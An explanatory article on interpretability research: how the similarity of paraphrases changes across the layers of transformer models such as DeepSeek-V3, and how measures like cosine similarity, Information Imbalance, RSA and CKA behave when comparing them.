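# How the similarity of paraphrases changes from layer to layer in transformer language models

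## What happens to two paraphrases inside a transformer?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers, from a dozen in small models to about a hundred in large ones. After every layer, it holds a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each piece of the text. If a developer has published a model, anyone can run a sentence through it and record these vectors. Researchers use them to study in which layers the meaning of a sentence takes shape.

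One way to do this is to compare paraphrases, sentences with approximately the same meaning in different words or structure. If the vectors reflect only the wording, two paraphrases should stay apart at every layer. If meaning comes to dominate at some depth, they should draw together there. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, applied this test to DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters that the Chinese company DeepSeek has made freely available. One of their pairs runs:

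> We must carefully observe the rules
>
> The rules must be followed with care

### From words to vectors

The model first splits each sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually one token each. Every token has a number in the vocabulary. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), the words "thanks for all the" become 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. The model uses the number to pick a row from a table with one row per vocabulary entry. That row is the token's embedding, a vector whose values the model learned in training. The vector had 512 values in the original transformer and can have more than ten thousand in a large model.

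The lookup doesn't depend on context. "Rules" gets the same embedding in both sentences, and so does "must". "Observe" gets the same vector whether the sentence is about observing rules or stars, and "followed" gets the same vector whether somebody is following a rule or a car. The two verbs mean the same thing here only because they go with "rules", and at this stage nothing connects verb and noun. The embeddings also don't encode word order. The simplest designs add a second vector for each token's position, while many newer ones introduce position during attention, the operation that connects tokens with one another.

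### What each layer adds

The embedding is the starting value of a running vector, one per token, to which every layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running vector the residual stream. Its value for one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the hidden state h after layer l is

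hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where aₗ is the output of the layer's attention and mₗ the output of its feed-forward part. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write out what follows from repeating this step: the hidden state at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything that attention and the feed-forward parts have added up to that point. No layer overwrites the vector. Information that one layer has added stays in the sum, as Elhage and colleagues point out, unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. (Some newer designs depart from the single sum. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes one in which later layers can select among the separate outputs of earlier ones.)

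Attention moves information from one token's residual stream to another's. The model computes three shorter vectors from each hidden state, called the query, key and value. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query entry by entry with the key of each token it may draw on, adds up the products and divides by a constant. This gives one score per token. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds up the results, multiplies the sum by another matrix and adds the output to the token's residual stream. Each layer runs many of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices.

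The feed-forward part works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's hidden state by a matrix to produce a longer vector (2,048 entries instead of 512 in the original transformer), applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative entries to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to restore the original length. Barez and colleagues say that it typically transforms features and retrieves facts.

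In the second sentence, a head that puts a large weight on "rules" when it updates "followed" would add information about the noun to the verb's stream. The feed-forward part could then shift the verb's meaning towards "complied with". The architecture allows this, but the actual computation may be spread over many heads and layers. DeepSeek-V3 also modifies both parts. It uses a compressed form of attention, and its feed-forward part has many alternative "experts", only a few of which run for any one token.

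### Why a token can draw only on what came before

DeepSeek-V3 is a decoder model, which generates text from left to right. It learns by predicting the next token at every position in its training texts. This training would not work if the model could attend to later tokens, because its input would then include the answer. Causal attention prevents this by setting the attention score of every later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero.

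A token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so the same word can have different context available in two paraphrases. "Rules" is the last word of the first sentence, so its hidden state can gather information from the whole sentence. In the second sentence, "rules" starts from an identical input but can draw only on "The" and itself, however many layers the model has, so it may carry little more than the meaning of a noun phrase. With the verbs, the second sentence provides the more useful context. "Followed" comes after "rules", so the model can settle its sense immediately, while "observe" comes before its object, so the model can work out which sense is meant only at a later token.

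So a word-by-word comparison of the two sentences would be unfair, because the whole meaning is available only towards the end of each, where one has "the rules" and the other "with care". Researchers get round this by pooling, which combines the hidden states of several tokens (the last three in the DeepSeek-V3 experiment) into one vector per sentence before they compute a similarity score.

### From the last hidden state to the next token

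After the final layer, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, which the model uses to pick the next token. The final hidden state of "rules" in the first sentence therefore determines what comes after "rules", and the same is true of "care".

Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, which goes straight from embedding to output scores. It can learn only which token tends to follow which, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". In such a model, the two sentences about rules would have nothing in common beyond their individual words. Any further similarity between them in a full transformer must come from the layers between the embedding and the output.

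Jurafsky and Martin describe the residual stream as representing the current token in the early layers and usually the next token in the highest layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found signs of a division about halfway up. In Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the amount each layer adds relative to the existing stream drops sharply near the middle and grows again only in the last few layers. When they skipped a layer in the second half for the earlier tokens of a text, the computations for later tokens hardly changed, apart from some special layers at the very top. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the prediction of the next token. Most of these tests used ten grade-school maths problems, so the division may fall at a different point for short statements about rules.

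The same work supports comparing models with different numbers of layers by relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. For example, layer 20 of 40 and layer 40 of 80 both have a relative depth of 0.5. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from each layer of a shallower Qwen model to each layer of a deeper, separately trained one, and layers at the same relative depth matched best.

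### What counts as a paraphrase

In logic, two sentences are equivalent only if they are true in the same circumstances. Few everyday paraphrases meet this standard. In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy (2013) require only that paraphrases express approximately the same meaning in different words, and they list 25 operations that produce such pairs. They accept "their buses seat 40 students each" and "their buses cram in 40 students each" as paraphrases, although only the second implies a complaint.

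The pair about rules combines several rewordings. The active verb becomes passive, "followed" replaces "observe", and the adverb "carefully" becomes the phrase "with care". The second sentence also drops the subject "we", which leaves open who has the duty. Even a perfect representation of meaning would therefore represent the two sentences slightly differently.

People also disagree about what counts as a paraphrase. Bhagat and Hovy had two annotators judge sentence pairs made with each operation. The annotators accepted 95% of synonym swaps and 85% of changes between active and passive, but only 30% of pairs that exchanged a device for its operator, as in "the plane took off" for "the pilot took off". Their agreement had a kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Say It Another Way* (2025), which used paraphrases to audit language models, also reports that judgments varied between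 annotators, particularly for synonyms, which Bhagat and Hovy's annotators had nearly always accepted.

Word overlap is a poor guide to whether two sentences mean the same thing. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) illustrates this with the sentence "The committee voted to approve the budget on Tuesday." Moving "on Tuesday" to the front and writing "approved the budget by vote" preserves the meaning, while changing only "approve" to "reject" reverses the decision. To try to separate wording from meaning in their data, Acevedo and colleagues asked ChatGPT for loose paraphrases with a different sentence structure, then kept only pairs whose word overlap was below 0.65. Some overlap remains. For example, the pair about rules shares "the", "rules" and "must".

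### A rise, a peak and a fall

Acevedo and colleagues report that, for pairs of this kind, similarity in DeepSeek-V3 is low in the early layers, high in the central ones and lower again at the last layer. The smaller Qwen2-7b shows much the same pattern. Gemma3-12b also has a peak, but it comes much earlier and is followed by a deep dip.

Acevedo and colleagues suggest that similarity starts low because the early layers are still processing the surface form of the input, which differs between paraphrases. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports consistent evidence from a comparison across models. Sentences with their words scrambled align nearly as well as intact ones at the first layer, but their alignment falls with depth, while paraphrases become more aligned and overtake them within the early layers. However, many paraphrases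 share words, and shared words have identical embeddings, so we cannot tell from different wording alone how low similarity should start.

Two sentences about following rules resemble each other in topic and vocabulary as well as in what they assert, and they may also share grammatical features. Any of these resemblances could produce the peak in similarity in the middle layers. To attribute the peak to meaning, one has to show that it persists when the other resemblances are absent, and that sentences which share only structure or words do not produce the same peak.

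The fall in similarity at the end may reflect the last layer's role in producing a prediction, since what can follow "rules" may differ from what can follow "care". The model may have discarded the shared content by then. Or the content may still be in the residual stream, where additions persist by default, but new material for the prediction now dominates the distances between vectors. A similarity score alone cannot distinguish these two cases.

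### Why the choice of layer matters

Much research on language models starts by taking hidden states from one chosen layer. Barez and colleagues describe probes, which are small classifiers trained on hidden states to test for a property, such as part of speech or a behaviour that does not show in the output. If the hidden states at the chosen layer mostly reflect wording, a probe for content may learn to recognise phrasings and fail on a sentence that makes the same point in different words.

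Studies that compare models with the brain suggest that the best layer to use depends on whether a researcher is looking for single words or the sense of a passage. *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026) matched electrical recordings from people's scalps to hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. The match for individual words was best one or two layers into the model and declined steadily from there. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews studies in which the fit with the brain's language regions is strongest in middle layers, or about three quarters of the way up, and cites evidence that final layers become too specialised for the training task.

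The layer best for comparing content may still be a poor guide to what the model will answer. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) examines cases where rewording a question turns a correct answer into a wrong one. For one question with the answer "Greek", one paraphrase led the model to answer "film" and another led it to answer "English". In the early and middle layers, the original and reworded questions differed little in how strongly they favoured the right answer over the wrong one. The gap opened in the later layers. The small gap before then could mean either that the model represents both questions alike or that neither version favours any answer yet.

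## How is the similarity of two wordings measured at each layer?

A depth profile plots a measured quantity against layer. To make one for paraphrases, a researcher turns the hidden states at each layer into one vector per sentence and scores how similar the vectors are. The scores must be comparable between layers, which is difficult because some common measures rise and fall through a model for reasons unrelated to meaning.

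### Cosine similarity and its baseline

The most common measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v. To compute it, one multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by both lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + u₃v₃ + …) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. If hidden states were spread evenly in all directions, unrelated sentences would score close to 0. The cosines of random vectors with d entries average 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.25 for 16 entries but only 0.016 for 4,096. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) compares real models with this benchmark. The models' average cosines are far higher than evenly spread vectors would plausibly produce.

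Hidden states tend to point in similar directions even for unrelated sentences, a property known as anisotropy. In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured it in ten recent models by pairing unrelated questions. The average cosine ranged from 0.79 in Aya-Expanse-8B to 0.98 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. A cosine of 0.9 between two paraphrases would therefore be well above the baseline in the first model and below it in the second.

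The baseline also depends on which vectors one compares. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.2 between the last hidden states of different prompts in a Llama model and a Mistral model, and about 0.8 in a Pythia model. Park and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of a question and found 0.87 or slightly more for both of their Llama models. Averaging may not be the only cause of the gap between the Llama results, because the model versions and texts also differed, and questions resemble one another in form.

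Much of the anisotropy comes from an offset that all hidden states share. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) computes an average vector for each token type and then the centre of all these averages. This centre's distance from the origin grows from 35 to 379 across the layers of GPT-2 and from 25 to 424 across those of Gemma-2. The distance from a typical token type to the centre is about 0.8 times the centre's distance from the origin in GPT-2's early and middle layers, but only 0.3 times at the last layer.

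For a rough estimate of the effect on a depth profile, suppose that two token types differ from the centre in directions perpendicular to it and to each other, and let q be the ratio just given. Their cosine is then 1/(1 + q²), which is 0.61 when q is 0.8 and 0.92 when q is 0.3. The raw cosine would therefore rise by about 0.3 towards the end of GPT-2 even if the relations between words had not changed.

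Researchers can track anisotropy layer by layer. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures it in two ways for computer code, where the same problem arises. One measure is the average cosine over 10,000 random pairs. The other is the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors. This ratio is near 0 if the vectors point in all directions and cancel out, and near 1 if they share a dominant direction.

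### A few very large values

The cosine is a sum over entries, so one large entry can dominate it. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1. If the third entry of both becomes 10, the cosine rises to 0.98, although the difference between the vectors is unchanged.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed that this happens in real models. They took 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and split each cosine into the contributions of the individual entries. In the final layer of GPT-2, the average cosine was 0.885. One entry out of 768 contributed 76% of it, and the top three together contributed 97%. These few entries also largely determined which pairs looked similar. When the top three were removed, the cosines over the other 765 entries explained only 23% of the variance in the original ones. The entries that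 dominated the cosine were not the ones that mattered most for the model's predictions.

Outliers of this kind necessarily increase anisotropy because they shift all vectors in one direction, as *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) points out. That paper also found that some of these outliers make it harder to match sentences across languages by similarity.

The largest outliers, called massive activations, are a handful of entries with 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size, according to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026). Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them through several Llama and Qwen models. They occur in only a few tokens, appear within one or two early steps, stay almost constant through the middle of the model and vanish near the end. In Llama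 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the feed-forward part of the second layer adds them to the residual stream. The feed-forward part of the 31st layer cancels them by adding values of equal size and opposite sign.

If two sentence vectors each include a token with massive activations, their cosine could rise early, stay level through the middle layers and fall at the end, whatever the sentences mean. One would expect roughly the same profile if meaning dominated the middle layers. Averaging over a whole sentence doesn't remove the problem. An ordinary hidden state with 4,096 entries of typical size 1 has a length of 64. A single entry of 1,000 or more makes a token's vector at least about 16 times as long, so that token can outweigh most of the others in the average.

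### Subtracting the mean, clipping and comparing with random pairs

The simplest remedy is to average the vectors of all sentences at a layer and subtract that average from each vector. In the example with three entries, the average is (0, 0, 10), and subtracting it restores the cosine of −1. This removes any constant offset, but an entry that varies strongly from sentence to sentence can still dominate the cosine.

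Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also divided each entry by its standard deviation, so that all entries counted about equally. The cosines then agreed better with human judgments of how similar words are. Late layers had seemed to represent words much worse than earlier ones, but this decline disappeared after the division. Their models date from 2018 and 2019 and their test used single words, but the result shows that a fall in similarity near the output can come from the measure.

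In their experiment on paraphrases, Acevedo and colleagues clipped extreme values, replacing every value below the 5th percentile or above the 95th with the value at that percentile. Clipping reduces an entry of 1,000 times the typical size to the upper end of the normal range. But it also changes a tenth of all values, possibly including some that carry information about the sentence.

Researchers can also leave the vectors as they are and correct the score. Park and colleagues estimate the average cosine μ of random pairs and convert a measured cosine s into

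(s − μ) / (1 − μ)

The corrected cosine is 0 for a pair that is no more similar than chance and 1 for identical directions. With a baseline of 0.90, a raw cosine of 0.95 becomes 0.5. The correction is unstable when the baseline is close to 1. With a baseline of 0.98, a difference of 0.01 in the raw cosine becomes a difference of 0.5. Park and colleagues warn that this can exaggerate differences in the lower layers, and they plot their layer-by-layer curves with raw values.

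### Comparing neighbourhoods

Another approach is to compare only which wordings are closest to each other, ignoring the actual similarity values. It is based on the Information Imbalance, which *Ranking the information content of distance measures* (2021) introduced to compare two measures of distance on the same data. *DADApy* (2022), a free software package, implements it.

Take N sentences, and let A be the set of their vectors at some layer and B the set of vectors of their paraphrases. Within A, measure the distance from sentence i to every other sentence and rank the others, so that the closest has rank 1. Call the rank of sentence j as seen from sentence i rᴬ(i, j). Do the same within B to get rᴮ(i, j). Then find the nearest neighbour of each sentence in A and look up the rank of the same pair in B. The Information Imbalance from A to B is the average of these ranks, multiplied by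 2/N:

Δ(A → B) = (2/N²) × the sum of rᴮ(i, j) over all pairs with rᴬ(i, j) = 1

If the two sets are unrelated, the rank in B is equally likely to be anything from 1 to N − 1. Its average is N/2, so the Information Imbalance is 1. If all nearest neighbours coincide, every rank is 1 and the Information Imbalance is 2/N, which is close to 0 for a large set.

The Information Imbalance between two sets of vectors depends on which set is used to predict the other. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) illustrated this with artificial data in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*. They drew random vectors X with ten entries and produced a second set, Y, by mixing the entries of each X and adding noise. Some of the mixtures also discarded part of the information in X. The Information Imbalance showed that neighbours in X predicted neighbours in Y better than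 the reverse.

For paraphrases the direction is of less interest, so Acevedo and colleagues average the two values and subtract the result from 1:

neighbourhood similarity = 1 − ½ [Δ(A → B) + Δ(B → A)]

This score is second-order, meaning that it compares the relations among the original sentences with the relations among their paraphrases. Suppose that the nearest neighbour of "We must carefully observe the rules" among the originals is a sentence about obeying orders. If the score is high, the paraphrases of these two sentences are typically near neighbours among the paraphrases. A high score does not mean that the first sentence lies close to its own paraphrase, "The rules must be followed with care", because the formula does not include the distance between a sentence and its paraphrase.

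For the same reason, the score stays the same if one set as a whole moves, rotates or grows relative to the other. Acevedo and colleagues give this as an advantage over the cosine, since a shared offset has no effect on distances within a set. This is only true of distances between unscaled vectors, however, and their experiments first scaled every vector to length 1. The nearest neighbour is then the sentence with the highest cosine, and an offset can change which sentence that is. The effect should be small if the offset is large and constant, because the order of the cosines then depends almost entirely on how the vectors differ at right angles to the offset.

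The score also has a fixed baseline for unrelated sentences, which the raw cosine lacks. When Acevedo and colleagues shuffled the sentences so that each was matched with an unrelated one, the similarity was about 0 at every layer of DeepSeek-V3.

### An example with five sentences

Suppose a layer represents each sentence by a single number, with the originals between 0 and 12 and their paraphrases between 100 and 112. The table gives these positions, the nearest neighbour of each sentence within each set, and that neighbour's rank in the other set.

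| Sentence | Original | Paraphrase | Nearest original | Its rank among paraphrases | Nearest paraphrase | Its rank among originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 110 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 107 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 12 | 112 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Sentence 3 causes the problem. Among the originals, it is at position 3 and its nearest neighbour is sentence 2. Among the paraphrases, it is at the other end of the group, where sentences 5 and 4 are both closer to it, so sentence 2 ranks only third.

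The ranks among the paraphrases add up to 8, so the Information Imbalance from originals to paraphrases is 2/25 × 8 = 0.64. In the other direction the ranks add up to 9, which gives 0.72. The average is 0.68, and the neighbourhood similarity is 0.32.

This score is better than it looks, because the maximum is below 1. When all nearest neighbours coincide, every rank is 1 and the score is 1 − 2/N, where N is the number of sentences. The maximum is 0.6 with five sentences. With about 2,000, as in the paraphrase experiment, it is 0.999, so the difference from 1 is negligible.

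### How high is a score of 0.8?

Rearranging the formula gives the average rank of a nearest neighbour in the other set as (1 − similarity) × N/2. With 2,000 sentences, a score of 0.8 means an average rank of 200. The typical neighbour is still in the top tenth of the list, but 199 other sentences may be closer.

Different patterns of ranks can produce the same average of 200. All neighbours may have dropped to around rank 200, or four sentences in five may have kept their nearest neighbour while the remaining fifth have random ones, with an average rank of 1,000. The second case would suggest that the model handles most paraphrases perfectly and fails on the rest.

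As another reference point, Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues compared random vectors of 100 independent entries with shortened versions that kept only some of them. The Information Imbalance was 0.2, which corresponds to a similarity of 0.8, when the two versions shared roughly a quarter of the entries. Two sets of vectors can therefore have a high similarity score and still differ greatly. The entries of hidden states are not independent, however, so this figure is only a guide.

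### Finding the paraphrase directly

A more direct test is to check whether a sentence's own paraphrase is among the closest to it of all the paraphrases. Acevedo and colleagues also ran this test, using recall at 3, the share of sentences whose own paraphrase is among the three with the highest cosine. With about 2,000 paraphrases, guessing would succeed about 0.15% of the time.

The five-sentence example shows how much the two approaches can differ. For every original, the closest paraphrase is the one at 100, which belongs to sentence 1. Direct retrieval therefore succeeds for only one sentence in five, no better than guessing, even though the neighbourhoods partly agree. Subtracting each set's average first puts the originals between −4.6 and 7.4 and the paraphrases between −6 and 6, and retrieval then succeeds for sentences 2, 4 and 5.

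Acevedo and colleagues used the same correction, subtracting the originals' average from each original and the paraphrases' average from each paraphrase. This removes the shared offset and anything that distinguishes the paraphrases as a group, such as more frequent use of the passive. The corrected similarity measures whether the model represents a sentence and its paraphrase in the same way relative to their groups, so it could be high even if the raw vectors are far apart.

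Retrieval can also succeed when neighbourhood similarity is low. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many unrelated sentences can be almost equally far from a given one, say at distances of 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2. If each paraphrase lies at a distance of 2 from its original, retrieval works every time. But a shift of 2 is enough to reorder neighbours whose distances differ by only 0.1, so the neighbourhood similarity may be low. Neither measure can replace the other. Some researchers use lexical distractors, which share most of their words with a sentence but mean something else, and check directly whether the paraphrase or the distractor is closer to that sentence. Their results may therefore differ from the neighbourhood scores without contradicting them.

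### Three other ways to compare sets of vectors

Neighbourhood overlap is the measure most similar to neighbourhood similarity. For each sentence, it is the share of the k nearest neighbours in one set that are also among the k nearest in the other, for a chosen k. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues point out that a neighbour that moves from place k to place k + 1 counts as lost, although it has hardly moved. With 2,000 sentences, an average rank of 20 still gives a neighbourhood similarity of 0.98, while the overlap with k = 10 could be close to 0.

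Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the dissimilarity of every pair of sentences in one set, does the same in the other set, and correlates the two lists, usually by rank. With 2,000 sentences there are almost two million pairs, of which at most 2,000 connect a sentence to its nearest neighbour. The score therefore mostly reflects the large-scale layout of the sentences, such as which topics are far apart.

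*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* uses simulated data to show that ordinary RSA and a version restricted to close neighbours can give very different results. The simulation places 20 points in five groups. If the groups swap places but keep their internal arrangement, the restricted version gives a perfect 1.00 and ordinary RSA only 0.14. If the groups stay put and the points within them swap places, the restricted version gives −0.16 and ordinary RSA 0.93. For pairs of real language models on text from the web, the paper reports agreement of about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences but only 0.10 in the smallest neighbourhoods. Two sets of hidden states can therefore group sentences into similar broad topics but differ in which sentences are closest to each other.

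Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also uses all pairs. In its linear form, one subtracts the average vector from each set and fills a table K with the products of every vector in A with every other, and with itself. A second table L holds the same products for B. CKA is the cosine between the two tables:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA runs from 0 to 1. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues tested it on the shortened random vectors described above, with 2,500 samples. When the full vectors had 10,000 entries, CKA was close to 1 even when the shortened version contained only a small fraction of them. Both neighbourhood measures still distinguished small fractions from larger ones. The Information Imbalance was more sensitive when the two versions had little in common, and neighbourhood overlap was more sensitive when they had a lot in common.

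A likely reason is that each table includes the product of every vector with itself. These products are always large and positive, so they agree between any two sets. For N samples of unrelated random vectors with p entries each, CKA is roughly p/(p + N). With 2,500 samples, that is 0.04 for 100 entries and 0.8 for 10,000. Real hidden states vary in far fewer directions than they have entries, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

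The risk is greatest when a researcher joins the vectors of many tokens end to end. To compare English sentences with their Italian translations, Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues joined 20 hidden states of DeepSeek-V3, each with 7,168 entries, into vectors with more than 143,000 entries. In the first layers, similarity was very high by CKA but low by the Information Imbalance and neighbourhood overlap. The researchers suspect that the high CKA values are an artefact of the huge number of dimensions. Similarity was still greatest in the central layers by all three measures.

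Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), by contrast, compared layers within and between five models of about seven billion parameters each in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They found that CKA broadly agreed with the Information Imbalance, while RSA and neighbourhood overlap gave no interpretable results. They used vectors with 4,096 entries and 10,000 samples at a time. CKA should be much less inflated when there are more samples than entries, which may explain why it worked better for them. Their result for neighbourhood overlap is harder to reconcile with the translation results, where it showed the same pattern as the Information Imbalance at lower values.

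### From several tokens to one sentence vector

All these measures need one vector per sentence. Researchers commonly pool the hidden states by keeping only the last token's hidden state, concatenating the hidden states of several tokens into one long vector, or averaging them.

Cheng and colleagues chose the last token because only it can draw on the whole text and the model uses it to predict what comes next. But its representation only has to contain what helps with that prediction, which need not include the full meaning of the sentence.

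Concatenation preserves token order because each token has its own place in the long vector. It therefore compares the third token from the end of one sentence with the third from the end of another, even if their roles differ. It also requires the same number of tokens from every sentence, so the shortest sentence limits how many can be used. Averaging has neither restriction and keeps the vector short, but it discards token order. It keeps only information that several tokens share or that is strong in at least one of them.

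Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues compared all three on English sentences of 40 to 80 tokens from novels and their Italian translations. They left out the last two tokens of each sentence, which were nearly always punctuation marks and would have made the vectors similar for trivial reasons. In DeepSeek-V3, the last remaining token gave the weakest signal and the average of many tokens the strongest, with concatenation in between. The peak values of neighbourhood overlap, measured with 20 tokens for the average and the concatenation, illustrate the difference:

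| Pooling | Peak neighbourhood overlap |
|---|---|
| Last token only | about 0.1 |
| 20 tokens, concatenated | about 0.2 |
| 20 tokens, averaged | about 0.4 |

In the deep layers, averaging more tokens improved the match at every step, but concatenating more tokens did not improve it as steadily. The researchers conclude that DeepSeek-V3 spreads the meaning of a sentence over many tokens. Averaging also has a built-in advantage for translations because it ignores word order, which differs between Italian and English. Concatenation's advantage over the single token can't come from ignoring word order, so it is better evidence that the other tokens carry relevant information.

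In the DeepSeek-V3 experiment, averaging gave higher similarity than concatenation for paraphrases. Concatenation gave higher similarity for syntax twins, which have the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings. The choice of pooling method therefore shifts the balance between meaning and structure before similarity is calculated, so the heights of two profiles are comparable only if both use the same method.

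The paraphrase experiment could average only the last three tokens of each sentence, because its shortest sentences had no more than three. If each word were one token and there were no full stop, the vectors for the pair about rules would come from "observe the rules" and "followed with care". These endings share no words, but their hidden states can contain information from earlier words. With novels, 20 tokens cover a quarter to half of each sentence. Since the match between translations improved as more tokens were averaged, averaging only three may understate how similar a model's representations of two paraphrases are.

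## What did the DeepSeek-V3 experiment on paraphrases find?

Acevedo and colleagues found that the only clear fall in the similarity of paraphrases in DeepSeek-V3 comes at the very last layer. One might expect the fall to begin earlier, since a model's late layers prepare its output. They released the experiment in January 2026, and the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted it for its 2026 meeting.

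### Making the sentence pairs

Google's chatbot Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the original sentences. The researchers first asked it for 250 templates, each a sequence of parts of speech. For example, "We must carefully observe the rules" fits the template "pronoun, modal verb, adverb, verb, article, plural noun". Each template had to produce statements of 6 to 10 words without proper nouns. The researchers then asked for up to 100 sentences per template, but Gemini usually wrote far fewer. They checked the output by hand and dropped templates whose sentences regularly sounded odd or that had fewer than five sentences. This left 2,098 sentences in 96 templates, about 22 per template. Typical sentences are "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "He wrote a long letter yesterday".

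ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases from batches of 100 sentences. It was told to give each sentence a loose, natural-sounding paraphrase with a different syntactic structure. The suggested methods included using synonyms, switching between active and passive, changing main clauses into relative clauses and replacing adverbs with prepositional phrases. ChatGPT was also told to use cleft constructions, such as "It was the rules that we observed", sparingly.

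Acevedo and colleagues then kept only pairs with a word overlap below 0.65. This left roughly 2,000 pairs from 2,098 sentences, so the filter can have removed only a few. The limit is also fairly loose. If overlap means the share of the original's words that reappear in the paraphrase, a six-word sentence can keep three of its words and a ten-word sentence can keep six, and the pair about rules would score 0.5. By comparison, the average overlap between the originals and their syntax twins, which have unrelated meanings, was 0.1. The filter therefore removes near-copies but leaves many pairs that share words.

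The researchers report checking the original sentences by hand, along with samples of the translations used in other parts of the study. They report no such check for the paraphrases, so some pairs may match less well than intended. Such errors are unlikely to have created the peak in the middle layers, because a paraphrase with the wrong meaning would reduce similarity most in the layers where meaning matters most, and so lower the peak.

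The templates are a more serious complication. About 22 originals share each template, so a sentence has many neighbours with the same structure. If ChatGPT turned most of the sentences from one template into passives, the paraphrases would also have similar structures and could remain neighbours for that reason alone. Acevedo and colleagues used syntax twins and centroids to examine how much structure contributes.

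### Recording the vectors

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active for any one token, but different tokens use different ones, so the whole model has to be available. Acevedo and colleagues ran it on 16 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Analysing the stored vectors took much less computation, at one or two minutes per similarity curve.

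The researchers recorded the residual stream at each layer for the last three tokens of every sentence. Averaging the three vectors gives one with 7,168 entries, and concatenating them gives one with 21,504. The researchers based the number three on the length of the shortest item in the data. This item can't be one of the original sentences, which have at least six words and therefore at least six tokens. It may be a translation, since the researchers used the same number for translations and paraphrases, and some languages need few tokens for a short statement.

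If every word is one token, the last three tokens make up half of a six-word sentence and 30% of a ten-word one. These shares are similar to those in the group's earlier experiment with translations, but an average over three tokens depends much more on each token than an average over 20. The published examples have no full stop, so the last token belongs to the last word.

The researchers clipped extreme values, scaled every vector to length 1, and then measured the distances among the originals and, separately, among the paraphrases. The models store their hidden states with only two or three significant digits, so many distances came out exactly equal, which left the order of the neighbours undefined. The researchers broke these ties at random by converting the vectors to a more precise format before computing the distances.

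They then calculated the neighbourhood similarity at each layer. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeated the calculation five times, each time with a random half of the sentences. The spread of the results shows how much the curve depends on the choice of sentences from this set, but not how other kinds of sentences would behave.

### From the first layer to the last

Similarity starts very low. In the early layers, two sentences that are neighbours in their original wording are usually no longer close once ChatGPT has reworded them. For example, "We must carefully observe the rules" might be close to other sentences that end with "the" and a plural noun, while its paraphrase, "The rules must be followed with care", might be close to sentences that end with a phrase such as "with pride". There is no reason to expect the sentences in the second group to be paraphrases of those in the first.

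Similarity then rises gradually and peaks in the inner layers, where the neighbours of a sentence largely remain its neighbours when all the sentences are reworded. For example, a statement about obeying orders could be close to the one about rules both before and after the rewording, whatever words the two end with. Similarity is high over a broad range of layers, not just a few. The similarity of syntax twins varies little from layer to layer, so this dependence on depth is not a general property of matched sentences.

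Acevedo and colleagues report that lower similarity "only clearly emerges at the very last layer" of DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers, which leaves room for a slight decline before that. They say they could have expected lower similarity across the late layers, because these are oriented towards writing the output. They conclude that the model carries the semantic information from the central layers almost to the end.

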